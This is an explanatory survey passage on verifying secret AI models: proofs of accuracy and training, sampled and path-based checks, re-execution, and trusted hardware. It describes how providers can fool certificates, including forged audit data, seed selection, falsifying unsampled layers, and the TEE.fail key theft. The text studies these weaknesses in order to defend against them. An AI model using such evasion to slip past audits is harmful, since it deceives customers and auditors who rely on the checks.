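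The provider has proved that the model's error rate on S is at most t, but we want assurance that it is also at most t on new cases of the same kind.

If S is a large random sample and the model doesn't depend on it, the two error rates will almost certainly be close. But the rates may be unrelated if the provider had S while training. Anyone can download a public benchmark with its answers, and the certificate contains nothing about how the provider trained the model.

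Even a provider that never trains on the test items can get an inflated score by testing many models and reporting only the best. If 20 models would each answer 90 per cent of all possible questions correctly, the best of them will score about 95 per cent on average on a test of 100 questions. The provider can certify that result without mentioning the other models. The certificate is correct, but the extra five points are luck. With 10,000 questions, luck would add only about half a point.

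A larger test doesn't help if the provider chooses the benchmark after seeing the results. A model may really be good at one of 20 benchmarks and poor at the other 19, and the provider is free to certify only the good result. Both kinds of selection are hard to notice because outsiders never see the models and results that the provider leaves out. One remedy would be to announce each test in a public log before running it, naming the committed model, the benchmark and the measure. Customers could then treat an announced test without a published result as a failure, but they still couldn't tell whether the provider had run tests privately before announcing one.

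South and colleagues also consider secret benchmarks, where the public sees only a hash. Nobody can train on questions they have never seen, so a company or regulator that kept such a benchmark could set a trusted standard. But if the provider keeps the benchmark secret, outsiders learn nothing from the score, since the questions could be trivially easy. South and colleagues suggest proving additional facts about the hidden dataset, but somebody still has to decide which facts make a test good.

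### Committing before the test

A provider that commits to its weights before seeing a test can't adapt those weights to the test. Kang and colleagues built this order into a 2022 protocol for customers who want to check a model's accuracy before they buy the model or pay for its predictions.

1. The provider publishes the keys and the weight hash, and the customer publishes a hash of N labelled test items.
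2. Each side pays 2NE plus a small fee into escrow, where E is the cost of obtaining one labelled item.
3. The customer sends the test items to the provider, which can continue or withdraw.
4. If it continues, the provider returns the model's outputs with proofs.
5. If the model reaches the agreed accuracy, the customer pays 2NZ, where Z is the cost of one proof. If it doesn't, the customer receives the provider's 2NE.

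The right to withdraw protects an honest provider from a customer who submits wrongly labelled items to win the deposit. The provider can run its model on the items, see that it would fail, and withdraw. The customer then forfeits NP, where P is the cost of one ordinary inference. This roughly pays for the wasted run.

A provider with a bad model can withdraw too. It has then seen the test items and can train its next model on them, so the customer must never reuse those items. Kang and colleagues also require a separate deposit for each model, worth 1,000 times the cost of labelling part of the test set. They intend the deposit to stop one party from posing as many providers and to make malicious withdrawals unprofitable. Such a large deposit should also discourage a provider from entering 20 models and completing the test only with the luckiest.

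The size of the test determines how far luck can distort the score. For a random sample of N items, Hoeffding's inequality gives

> P(score exceeds true accuracy by more than ε) ≤ e^(−2Nε²)

(The paper prints N in the denominator, but its sample sizes fit the formula given here.) To keep this risk below 5 per cent, the customer needs 600 items for a margin of five percentage points and 14,979 for a margin of one. With the small image classifier that Kang and colleagues used, the proofs would cost $99.93 for the wider margin and $2,494.90, about 25 times as much, for the narrower one.

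### Six vulnerable schemes out of nine

Other designers paid less attention to the order of events. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, a paper from July 2026, examines nine schemes for certifying a secret model's accuracy, its fairness or the privacy of its training data, and finds six of them at least partly vulnerable. The weakness lies in what the schemes assume about data, and the paper doesn't claim that the cryptography is wrong.

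Three of the six schemes prove accuracy: one for decision trees, one for image networks (zkCNN) and one for a pipeline of older techniques (ezDPS). The three papers suggest testing on public datasets, which a provider can study before it commits to a model. Two fairness schemes give the provider even more control. In P2NIA, the provider supplies the test data itself. Confidential-PROFITT proves that a decision tree is fair on the provider's own training data, and assumes that the provider commits to the real data. The sixth, Confidential-DPproof, certifies privacy under an assumption about how often each person appears in the training data.

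Three schemes resist the attack. Kang and colleagues' protocol does so because the provider commits first. FairProof uses no test set and certifies the fairness of each customer's treatment. OATH can fall back on its record of real customers' questions.

The researchers simulated a provider that knows the audit data in advance, to measure how far a certified score can be from the truth. They trained decision trees, which classify a case through a series of yes-or-no questions, on six public datasets that include census and credit records. The provider could invent its training data. In one attack, the model was over 99 per cent accurate on the audit data but less than 30 per cent accurate on fresh records from the same source. The researchers also report that an attack can be effective when the provider knows only a small fraction of the audit data.

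The researchers also simulated an insurer that saves money by rejecting claims, using employment records in place of claims. The insurer's model rejected about as many cases as an honest model on the audit data, but nearly all cases on fresh data. For fairness, they used demographic parity, which compares how often two groups, here men and women, get a favourable decision. The gap was close to 0 on the audit data, meaning that both groups got favourable decisions at nearly the same rate. It was close to 1 on fresh data, meaning that nearly everyone in one group got a favourable decision and almost no one in the other did.

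The evidence for neural networks is weaker. Over ten runs on the employment data, a network averaged 88.82 per cent on the audit data and 69.83 per cent on fresh data. The gap is serious, but an auditor who demanded 95 per cent would have rejected the model anyway. The paper calls its experiments with neural networks preliminary, and its proof that the attack works covers only decision trees that the provider trains until they fit every record.

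Two seemingly obvious defences fail. The first is to demand a proof that the provider trained the model correctly on the data it committed to. The provider in these experiments could supply this proof, because it had forged only the data and had trained the model correctly on them. The second is to check whether the training data and the audit data appear to come from the same source. Two standard statistical tests, one for differences in averages and one for differences in spread, detected none of the forged datasets. The forged data matched the audit data more closely than honest data did.

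### Fresh data after the commitment

The paper's repair is a template called commit-sample-prove. The provider commits to the model, the auditor draws n new test items at random, and the provider proves the result on those items. The auditor allows for luck by accepting an error rate slightly above the target t:

> accept if the error rate on the sample is at most t + δ

If n is large enough, a model whose true error rate is at most t will almost always pass, and a model that passes almost certainly has a true error rate of at most t + 2δ. The probability of a mistake is at most 2e^(−2nδ²) in each direction. With 10,000 items and δ = 2 per cent, that is less than one in a thousand. If the target is 5 per cent, the auditor accepts up to 7 per cent errors in the sample and can then be confident that the true rate is at most 9 per cent. Halving δ to 1 per cent while keeping the same bound on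 the probability of a mistake takes 40,000 items.

Certifying fairness needs more data, because the accuracy of the comparison depends on the smaller of the two groups. With the same δ and the same risk, the paper's bound requires about 10,400 people in the smaller group. If that group makes up 5 per cent of the population, a random sample must include more than 200,000 people. Even then, a certificate for a gap of at most 5 percentage points guarantees only that the true gap is at most 13, because the margin for fairness is 4δ. An auditor could save effort by sampling the two groups separately.

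This repair needs no new cryptography. The accuracy proofs for decision trees, zkCNN and ezDPS fit the template directly, and zkLLMPoT already follows the same order. Confidential-PROFITT would need further analysis because it also checks fairness inside the tree.

The main drawback is that each audit needs new test data. The provider sees the items during the audit, so the auditor can't reuse them for that provider's next model, or for anyone else who might have obtained them. According to the paper, secure audits on public or reused test sets are unlikely. The paper suggests two ways to avoid collecting new data for each audit. The auditor and the provider could compute the score jointly with multi-party computation, which hides the test items from the provider but adds overhead. Or the auditor could keep checking answers to real customers, as OATH does, though customers then use the model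 before anyone knows how good it is.

Customers who run the audit themselves know that the data are fresh, but everyone else has to trust the auditor. A public log can show that the commitment came before the official release of the test items, but not that nobody leaked them earlier. Repeated attempts also weaken the guarantee. If a provider submits 100 bad models, each tested on new data, the chance that at least one passes may be as high as 7 per cent. The auditor should therefore count attempts and demand a larger sample from a provider that keeps submitting models.

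The mathematics also depends on future cases resembling the sample. An insurer's model that did well on last year's claims may do badly after an unusual flood. An average is also a poor measure of performance on rare cases, such as the inputs that trigger a backdoor.

### Proving the training as well

A customer who knew which data the provider trained on could rule out some of these tricks. For example, if the test items weren't in the training data, the model can't have memorised them. Proofs of training are meant to let customers check such facts without revealing the data.

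ZKAUDIT, which Waiwitlikhit and colleagues presented in 2024, was an early attempt to audit neural networks while keeping their data and weights hidden. The provider publishes a commitment to every training example. A public source of random numbers then sets the order of the examples in training, so the provider can't arrange them to its advantage. Training starts from random weights or from a public model, and the provider proves that it computed each weight update correctly. To answer each later audit question, the provider computes a function of the hidden data and weights and proves that the result is correct.

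One such function checks whether any training image resembles a copyright holder's work. For a set of 1,020 flower photographs, the check cost $108, or about 10 cents per image. A customer could presumably use the same kind of check to look for test items in the training data. The result would depend on how the function measures resemblance, and it might miss a reworded question.

ZKAUDIT works on a modest scale. Proving one training step on a single image took between 47.5 and 328.3 seconds, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. The resulting image classifiers were 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points less accurate than models trained normally. An audit that trains a film-recommendation model twice to see how changing the data affects its recommendations cost $8,456.

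Waiwitlikhit and colleagues name two major limitations. ZKAUDIT reveals the model's architecture, which mostly matters to providers that regard it as a trade secret. It also doesn't protect against poisoned data, which somebody has manipulated to make the model misbehave. The second limitation is more serious for customers. The invented training data in the 2026 experiments would pass through ZKAUDIT unless someone asked for an audit function that happened to expose it.

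Privacy certificates have a related problem. Differential privacy protects the people in a training set by adding random noise during training, so that no single record has much influence on the model. Confidential-DPproof proves that the provider followed this procedure. The amount of noise depends on how much one record can change the result, so the privacy guarantee assumes that each person contributes only one record. If the data contain several copies of someone's record, that person has less protection than the certificate states, even if the provider followed the procedure exactly. The commit-sample-prove template doesn't fix this, because the provider has to choose the training data.

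### Choosing the training seed

Training also depends on a random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the data. With most training methods, different seeds give slightly different models, and in many proofs of training, the provider picks the seed. The provider can train many models with different seeds, keep the one it likes best, and truthfully prove that it trained that one correctly.

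Tan, Gascón and colleagues, in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, measured how much a provider can change a model's predictions by choosing the training seed. They trained a reference model and then 1,000 others that differed only in their seeds. By choosing among seeds, a provider could bias up to 13.4 per cent of the confident predictions towards the opposite answer. The threshold for "confident" was loose, as it included every prediction with a probability below 45 or above 55 per cent. An insurer could choose a seed in order to reject a particular customer. A test on fresh data probably wouldn't reveal this, because the model's overall accuracy might hardly change.

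Taking the choice of seed away from the provider is hard. A customer could help choose it, but the provider can't practically repeat the training for every customer who wants to do so. A public source of random numbers, like the one ZKAUDIT uses, works for all customers, but the training then depends on an outside service that everyone must trust. The provider could also compute the seed by hashing its commitment to the training data, but it could then keep changing the commitment's random number until it got a seed it liked, as with audits selected by hash. Hashing the data themselves prevents this particular trick, but the provider must then prove that it hashed the right data, which adds considerable work.

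Tan and colleagues therefore ignore the training process and check how close the finished model is to the best possible one. This works for models whose loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, has a single lowest point. Call the weights at that point w*. Nobody may be able to compute w* exactly, but the slope of the loss at the provider's weights w limits how far away it can be:

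> distance from w to w* ≤ (slope of the loss at w) / λ

Here λ is the strength of regularisation, a standard penalty on large weights. For a model with one weight, the penalty guarantees that the slope grows by at least λ for every unit of distance from the lowest point, w*. If λ is 0.5 and the slope at w is 0.02, then w* is at most 0.04 away. If the provider proves that the slope is small, it doesn't matter which seed it used or how many models it tried, because every acceptable model lies close to w*.

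In tests on five datasets, models that met this condition kept nearly all of the best model's confident predictions. The proof doesn't get longer when training takes more steps, and one type of circuit shrank by a factor of up to 246. But the tests covered only logistic regression and support vector machines, two simple kinds of classifier. Tan and colleagues list some neural networks whose training can take a suitable mathematical form, but the formula doesn't apply to ordinary training of a large language model, which has no single lowest point.

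The method also leaves the provider in control of the training data, which determines where the lowest point is. A provider could therefore invent the data and prove that its model is close to the best fit for it, but that proof wouldn't help the customer.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* suggests that independent parties could vouch for the data by each signing their own record with a secret key. The provider would then prove that every training record has a valid signature from a different person, so copies of one person's record would fail the check. The paper leaves open how to do this efficiently and whether it would stop other kinds of forged data. Someone would also have to make sure that each key belongs to a real person, because otherwise the provider could sign invented records with keys it made itself.

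## Cheaper checks and secure hardware

How much a provider proves depends mostly on how much computation a proof takes. In the *zkComposer* measurements, Qu and colleagues' zkGPT system took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens, about 1,560 times as long as the 94.55 milliseconds the model needed to generate them. At that rate, a provider that proved only one answer in a thousand would spend more time computing proofs than generating answers. Other checks take less computation, but each adds an assumption that a full proof doesn't need.

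### What a full proof costs

Published times are hard to compare. Qu and colleagues reported less than 25 seconds for zkGPT, but Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, infer from the matrix sizes that this was for only 32 tokens.

Xia and colleagues give several reasons why proofs take so much time and memory. Graphics processors are good at multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, whereas proofs need arithmetic on field elements of 31 to 256 bits. The prover must also account for every intermediate value, so the witness, which contains those values, can exceed the machine's memory. zkGPT's peak memory use rose from 240.5 gigabytes for 64 tokens to 532.4 gigabytes for 256. Running zkGPT on more than 16 threads didn't make it faster, because the extra threads only waited for data. zkComposer divides the proof by layers and by stretches of text and proves the pieces in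 parallel, which made zkGPT up to 6.84 times faster. Even then, proving would take more than 200 times as long as generating the text.

DeepProve, Gailly and colleagues' system, proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, and up to 1,855 a minute when several machines share the work. The customer can check a proof in 1 to 3.7 seconds. But both models are small. GPT-2 has 124 million weights and this version of Gemma 3 has 270 million, while DeepSeek-V3 is more than 5,000 times the size of GPT-2. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of the models they sell.

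In 2026 several developers reported proofs for much larger models. The table converts their figures, and those of the 2024 system zkLLM, into tokens per second.

| System | Model | Number of weights | Tokens proved per second | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 124 million | 0.4 | 192-core server |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 124 million | 2.9 | One server without a graphics processor |
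| zkLLM | Not named | 13 billion | 2.6 | One A100 graphics processor |
| *Sable* | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 44 | One RTX PRO 6000 |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 53 | One H100 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 111 | One H100 |

The systems differ in security level, number format and input length, so the ranking is only rough. They also don't prove the same thing.

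*Sable* proves a whole reply, including the choice of each token. Proving a reply takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens, or about $16 per million tokens. Each proof is 106 to 477 mebibytes and takes 19 to 56 seconds to check on a single processor core. The system suits only models with public weights, and the customer gets an integer version of the model. For Qwen2.5-32B, this version ranks a different token first than the original does at about one position in seven. The integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored less than two percentage points below the originals on a general-knowledge test and a mathematics test.

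Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. According to the *Sable* paper, which presents a competing system, one FlashProve proof normally checks a single token, the most likely one to follow a text of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. The paper also reports that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling and that a reply the provider cut short would pass as a complete one. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent proposal despite its name, puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times the time the model needs to read the text.

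The evidence for Attestable is weaker because its speed figures come from the company's own blog. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that the company announced $20 million in funding in August 2026, called its measurements "alpha results", and listed a limit of about 16,000 tokens per text.

If a proof costs 50 times as much as generating the answer, proving every answer is still too expensive for an ordinary chatbot. Proving one answer in a hundred adds 50 per cent to the computing bill, and proving one in a thousand adds 5 per cent. Random audits with full proofs are therefore becoming affordable, at least for models of this size.

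In *VRMaaS*, Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) proved the output of reward models, which score the answers of other language models and return a single score instead of a long text. For models with 1 to 8 billion weights, the proofs took 49.8 to 206.1 seconds to make and 1.94 to 5.11 seconds to check. They recommend the proofs for delayed audits and for settling payments, where a few minutes' delay hardly matters.

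### Proving a sample of the work

A provider can also save money by proving only parts of the computation. *NanoZK* makes this easy by giving each layer its own proof. Extrapolating from smaller circuits, *NanoZK* estimates that a full proof for the 12 layers of GPT-2 would take about 14 minutes on a graphics processor, so proving six layers would take about seven.

The protection depends on how the auditor chooses the six layers. If the auditor draws them at random after the provider has committed to the values between all the layers, a provider that skips six layers to save half the computation escapes only if the auditor draws exactly the other six, a chance of 1 in 924. But a provider that wants to change one answer can falsify one layer and compute the other 11 honestly, and it escapes half the time. Partial proofs are therefore much better at preventing a provider from skipping half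 the computation than from falsifying a single answer.

NanoZK can also rank layers by Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the output depends on a layer's weights, and check the highest-ranked ones first instead of choosing at random. In GPT-2, the top half of the ranking accounted for 64.7 per cent of the total sensitivity, against 54.3 per cent for a random half. The paper calls this "an efficiency tool, not a security claim", because the method assumes that the provider doesn't know which layers the auditor will choose, or that the customer accepts a given probability of detection.

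That assumption is hard to defend when the weights are secret. Calculating the ranking requires the weights, so the provider can do it more easily than the auditor. The ranking also changes little from one collection of texts to another, so a provider could look up which layers come last and falsify one of them. An auditor who doesn't want to rely on the provider not knowing the ranking should choose the layers at random.

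*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) uses a modified copy of DeepProve's software to apply sampled layer proofs to models ranging from GPT-2 to a 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2. The result for the largest model comes from a single run. The researchers generated the public parameters themselves, which is fine for measuring speed, but a real service would need a proper setup ceremony.

Song's proposal goes further and samples small blocks of computation within the layers. The provider runs the service normally, in floating-point arithmetic, and records the inputs and outputs of its operations. It then commits to the record and proves that randomly chosen blocks are correct to within a rounding tolerance. If half the work is wrong, the chance that 105 samples all miss it is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Song allows for a provider that tries 2⁶⁴ different commitments to find one whose samples miss the errors, which raises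 its chance of success to about 2⁻⁴¹. The proof needs three such sets of samples, 315 in total, because it checks different kinds of work separately.

With these settings, the guarantee applies only when at least half the work is wrong. Song acknowledges that a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply and still pass. Lowering the threshold to a tenth takes 2,073 samples and makes the proof about 6.6 times as much work. Song argues that realistic fraud would affect more of the computation, since sending a request to a cheaper model makes nearly all of its blocks wrong. But the paper explicitly excludes one trick that could save about 70 per cent of the work of reading a long prompt. Song considers the trick exotic because its only purpose would be to deceive this check, but that might not deter a provider determined to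 cheat.

Sampling hasn't yet made these proofs fast, either. For a model with 0.6 billion weights, Song's prototype took 450 seconds with a weaker setting of 153 samples. Its main advantage over FlashProve is that the provider can keep serving the original model instead of an integer version.

### Following one path through the network

Anchuri and colleagues avoid cryptographic proofs of the computation altogether. Their method needs a published commitment to the weights and then works as follows:

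1. The provider runs the model and sends the answer, together with a commitment to all the intermediate values.
2. The customer sends a random number.
3. The random number selects one value in the output, one of the values that fed into it, one of the values that fed into that, and so on back to the input.
4. For each selected value, the provider reveals the value, everything that fed into it and the weights involved.
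5. The customer compares these with the two commitments and recalculates each selected value.

In the toy model with weights (3, 2) and input (4, 5), the intermediate values are u = 3 · 4 = 12 and v = 2 · 5 = 10, and the answer is u + v = 22. A provider that wants to answer 24 can claim that v is 12. Since u and the sum 12 + 12 = 24 are both correct, the check finds the error only when its path leads through v, which happens half the time.

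Checking random values without following a path would work less well. Anchuri and colleagues found that two models often differ only in their later layers, so a check in an early layer would usually pass. A path always includes late layers, and it ends at the customer's input, which the provider can't change.

Making the commitment for Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds, and revealing the values on a path takes far less. On the same machine, proving the same model with zkLLM took 388.3 seconds. The customer can check the path in about 12 milliseconds. The data for one path are about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM's proof.

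The price of this speed is a weaker form of soundness. Anchuri and colleagues call it other-model soundness and define it with three random choices: an advertised model M, a substitute M′ and a question x, each drawn from a given distribution. The provider runs M′ and commits to the values it really computed. The method has other-model soundness if

> P(M(x) and M′(x) differ by more than δ, and the customer accepts) ≤ ε

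They prove that two conditions are enough for this. Models that give different answers must usually have clearly different intermediate values, and the test must usually detect that difference. The error ε is at most the sum of the two failure rates.

Other-model soundness covers only a provider that honestly records the work of the wrong model, whereas ordinary soundness covers any cheating provider, including one that knows M and x and invents intermediate values to fit a false answer. Other-model soundness is also an average over the chosen distributions, but a real provider doesn't draw its substitute at random and could look for one that passes unusually often. The definition also excludes questions on which the two models give similar answers.

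The researchers tested the first condition on pairs of similar models. In one pair, one image classifier had learned to tell dogs from cats and the other to tell dogs from squirrels, and both recognised dogs well. On 3,522 pictures of dogs, with 50 random paths for each, the average discrepancy along a path never fell below 0.070, whereas an honest provider's would be zero apart from rounding. The researchers also compared the base and chat versions of the language model Llama-2-7B on 25 texts. The discrepancy was smallest in the first block of layers, at about 0.013, and largest in the last, at about 0.267. A lightly compressed copy of the same model would probably be harder to distinguish from honest rounding.

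They also tried to forge intermediate values. In the largest experiment, they searched for values that would fit a given output of the chat model and tested the results on about 3.5 million paths. No discrepancy was below 0.373. This is encouraging, but it shows only that these attempts failed, and other people may find better ones. Anchuri and colleagues describe soundness against any cheat as an open problem for language models.

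If only one of a layer's N values is false, a single random path finds it with probability 1/N. For a layer with 4,096 values, as in Llama-2-7B, the customer would need about 12,300 paths for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. The method therefore suits customers who worry about routine swaps to a cheaper model, whose effects spread through the whole network, but not those who fear that the provider has altered one important answer.

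As it stands, the method is also unsuitable for secret weights, because every path reveals some of them and a customer who made enough queries could collect the rest. Anchuri and colleagues suggest adding zero-knowledge proofs for the path alone, which should still take much less time than proving the entire computation.

### Running the model again

A customer can also check an answer by having a second company run the same model. If the two companies agree, the customer accepts the answer. If they disagree, a referee can find out which one is wrong without repeating all the work.

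Suppose the model has 32 layers and both companies have committed to the values after each layer. The referee first compares the values after layer 16. If the values match, the dispute is in the second half of the model, and otherwise it is in the first. After five comparisons, one layer is left, and the referee recalculates it. The same search can continue inside the layer until one operation remains. Anchuri and colleagues describe a version of this for two competing servers, in which the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the model's size.

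In an optimistic scheme, the second run happens only if somebody challenges the answer before a deadline. Otherwise, the customer accepts it. This adds almost no overhead as long as everyone is honest, but an unchallenged answer is reliable only if someone was checking.

At least one checker must be honest and have the weights. For an open model, that could be anyone with enough hardware. For a secret model, the provider would have to give a copy to a second company, and customers would have to believe that the two don't collude. Song concludes that such schemes don't fit a single closed provider that serves the public. A provider that already runs its model at two independent cloud companies might be an exception, although it still chooses both companies.

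The referee also needs both parties to get the same result when they are honest. If their graphics processors round differently, a referee that requires an exact match would wrongly rule against an honest party. The parties could agree to perform every operation in a fixed order, which would slow the computation somewhat, or the referee could allow for small differences.

*TAO* (2025) takes the second approach. It measures in advance how much the result of each type of operation varies between machines, and uses these tolerances to decide which part of the model to search next. When only one operation is left, the coordinator checks whether the difference is within the mathematical limit for rounding errors. If this limit is too generous to be useful, a committee votes, using error levels measured on real hardware. The loser pays a penalty. Customers must therefore trust the coordinator and,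 in some cases, most of the committee.

Song tested tolerances for single operations on five models, and none of 1.85 million honestly computed blocks exceeded its tolerance. Statistically, the true rate could still be as high as 1.6 in a million, in which case a proof with 315 samples would fail for up to one honest answer in about 2,000. The tests alone therefore don't confirm Song's target of one in a million, but the paper also offers a mathematical argument for it. When Song reduced the precision of all the matrix multiplications, blocks representing 68.1 per cent of that work exceeded the tolerance. A referee who checked one random block would therefore miss this swap about a third of the time, but a challenger who repeated the whole calculation would almost certainly notice it.

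### Attestation by secure hardware

Trusted execution environments replace the proof with a signed report from the processor. Current versions can protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system and programs. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, so the owner of the server can't read or change it by ordinary means. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Intel's version, TDX, works with Nvidia's graphics processors. The processors also encrypt the connections between them, so the weights and the customer's question stay protected throughout.

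A customer could use such a system as follows:

1. The provider publishes its serving software, or has an auditor examine it. The customer or the auditor builds the program and calculates its hash, known as the measurement.
2. The provider starts the virtual machine. While the software loads, the Intel processor measures it.
3. The customer sends a fresh random number, so that the provider can't reuse an old report. The Intel processor signs a report that contains the measurement, the random number and an encryption key created inside the virtual machine. The Nvidia processor signs a report on its own state.
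4. The customer checks both signatures with the manufacturers' public keys and compares the measurement with the expected one.
5. The customer encrypts the question with the key from the report, so only the measured software can read it and reply.

The measurement covers the software loaded at the start, which may not include the weights. The software must therefore hash the weights itself and stop if they don't match the commitment c. If it accepts any file the provider gives it, the customer has a valid report about a program that can serve any model.

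When everything works, the attestation report identifies the software that answered the question at the time. A late proof can't give the customer that assurance. If the tokeniser, hidden instructions, random token selection and output filter all run inside the virtual machine, the measurement can cover them too. The provider can also use ordinary floating-point arithmetic, since nobody has to translate the model into a circuit. But like a proof, attestation doesn't show whether the committed model is good or contains a backdoor.

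Secure hardware also slows the service very little. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a loss of 4 to 8 per cent of throughput on Nvidia's H100, and less with longer inputs or more simultaneous requests. According to earlier work cited in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), much of the loss arises when data move between the main processor and the graphics processor, and switching models takes longer. A provider that keeps one model in memory should therefore lose less than one that often switches models. Either way, the slowdown is tiny compared with that of producing a proof.

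In return, the customer has to trust that Intel and Nvidia keep their signing keys safe and put genuine keys only into genuine chips. Their firmware, the built-in software that controls the chips, must be free of serious errors. The customer also has to trust that the serving software does what its auditors think it does and that nobody with physical access to the machine tampers with it. Song adds that a protocol built on these processors doesn't extend to other AI chips, such as Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

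### Physical attacks

Physical access became the main worry in October 2025, when researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail. SecurityWeek explains that the attack places a device between the processor and its memory to observe the data passing between them. The data are encrypted, but SC Media reports that Intel and AMD use deterministic encryption, so the same data in the same place always look the same when encrypted. An observer can learn from the repetitions.

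The researchers used this to recover secret keys, including some that sign attestation reports. According to The Hacker News (2025), the equipment costs less than $1,000, and the attack worked on fully updated machines that still passed the manufacturers' own trust checks. The researchers also showed that the stolen keys undermine Nvidia's protection, because an attacker can run AI software unprotected while the reports falsely show it as protected. The news came weeks after two other attacks. Intel and AMD don't plan to issue fixes, according to SC Media.

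This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to detect a swapped model. According to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* page, secure hardware is meant to reduce the trust that users must place in remote servers they don't control, but in model swapping the suspect is often the server's owner. A provider with its own data centre has all the physical access it needs. A stolen key would let it sign a false report for any software it likes, and the customer would see nothing unusual.

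The attack still requires more effort and more accomplices than pointing an interface at a cheaper model. A large company would have to involve its own technicians in an obvious fraud, and a single witness could expose it. The company might consider that too risky for a small saving per request, but an anonymous reseller has less to lose.

The customer is safer if the provider doesn't control the machines. When a provider rents servers from an independent cloud company, it can't attach anything to them without that company's help. But the cloud company could attack the hardware and copy the provider's weights. Whoever holds the machines can break the hardware's security guarantee to the other party, so where to run the model depends on whether the customer or the provider has more to fear.

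### Combining the methods

Secure hardware and proofs have different weaknesses, so a provider could use both, attesting to every answer and proving a small random sample. A provider that had stolen a signing key could forge attestations but not proofs, so it would still fail an audit if a swapped model had changed the answer. The attestation would also make it harder to answer with a cheaper model and prepare a proof later. The attestation and the proof would have to contain the same commitment c, and the service would again need integer arithmetic or a tolerance.

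Without proofs, a customer of a closed model can use only attestation or tests of the returned text, and those tests can miss small changes to the model. For an open model, re-execution is usually simplest, since anyone can obtain the weights.

| Method | Added cost | Do the weights stay secret? | What the customer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full proof that hides the weights (FlashProve) | 71 to 93 times the time to read the text, according to Song | Yes | The cryptography, the circuit and the verifier program |
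| Full proof for open models (*Sable*) | 41 to 50 times the time to compute the tokens | No, they leak after many proofs | The same |
| Proofs of some layers (*NanoZK*) | Falls in proportion to the layers left out | Yes | The same, and a choice of layers that the provider can't predict |
| One random path (Anchuri and colleagues) | Milliseconds | No, each path reveals some | That a cheat runs another model and doesn't forge its intermediate values |
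| Re-execution with a referee (*TAO*) | Up to one further run of the model, plus the dispute | Not from the challenger | One honest challenger with the weights, and the referee |
| Secure hardware | 4 to 8 per cent of throughput on an H100, according to Chrapek and colleagues | Yes, unless someone breaks the hardware | The chip makers, their firmware and keys, the measured software, and whoever holds the machine |
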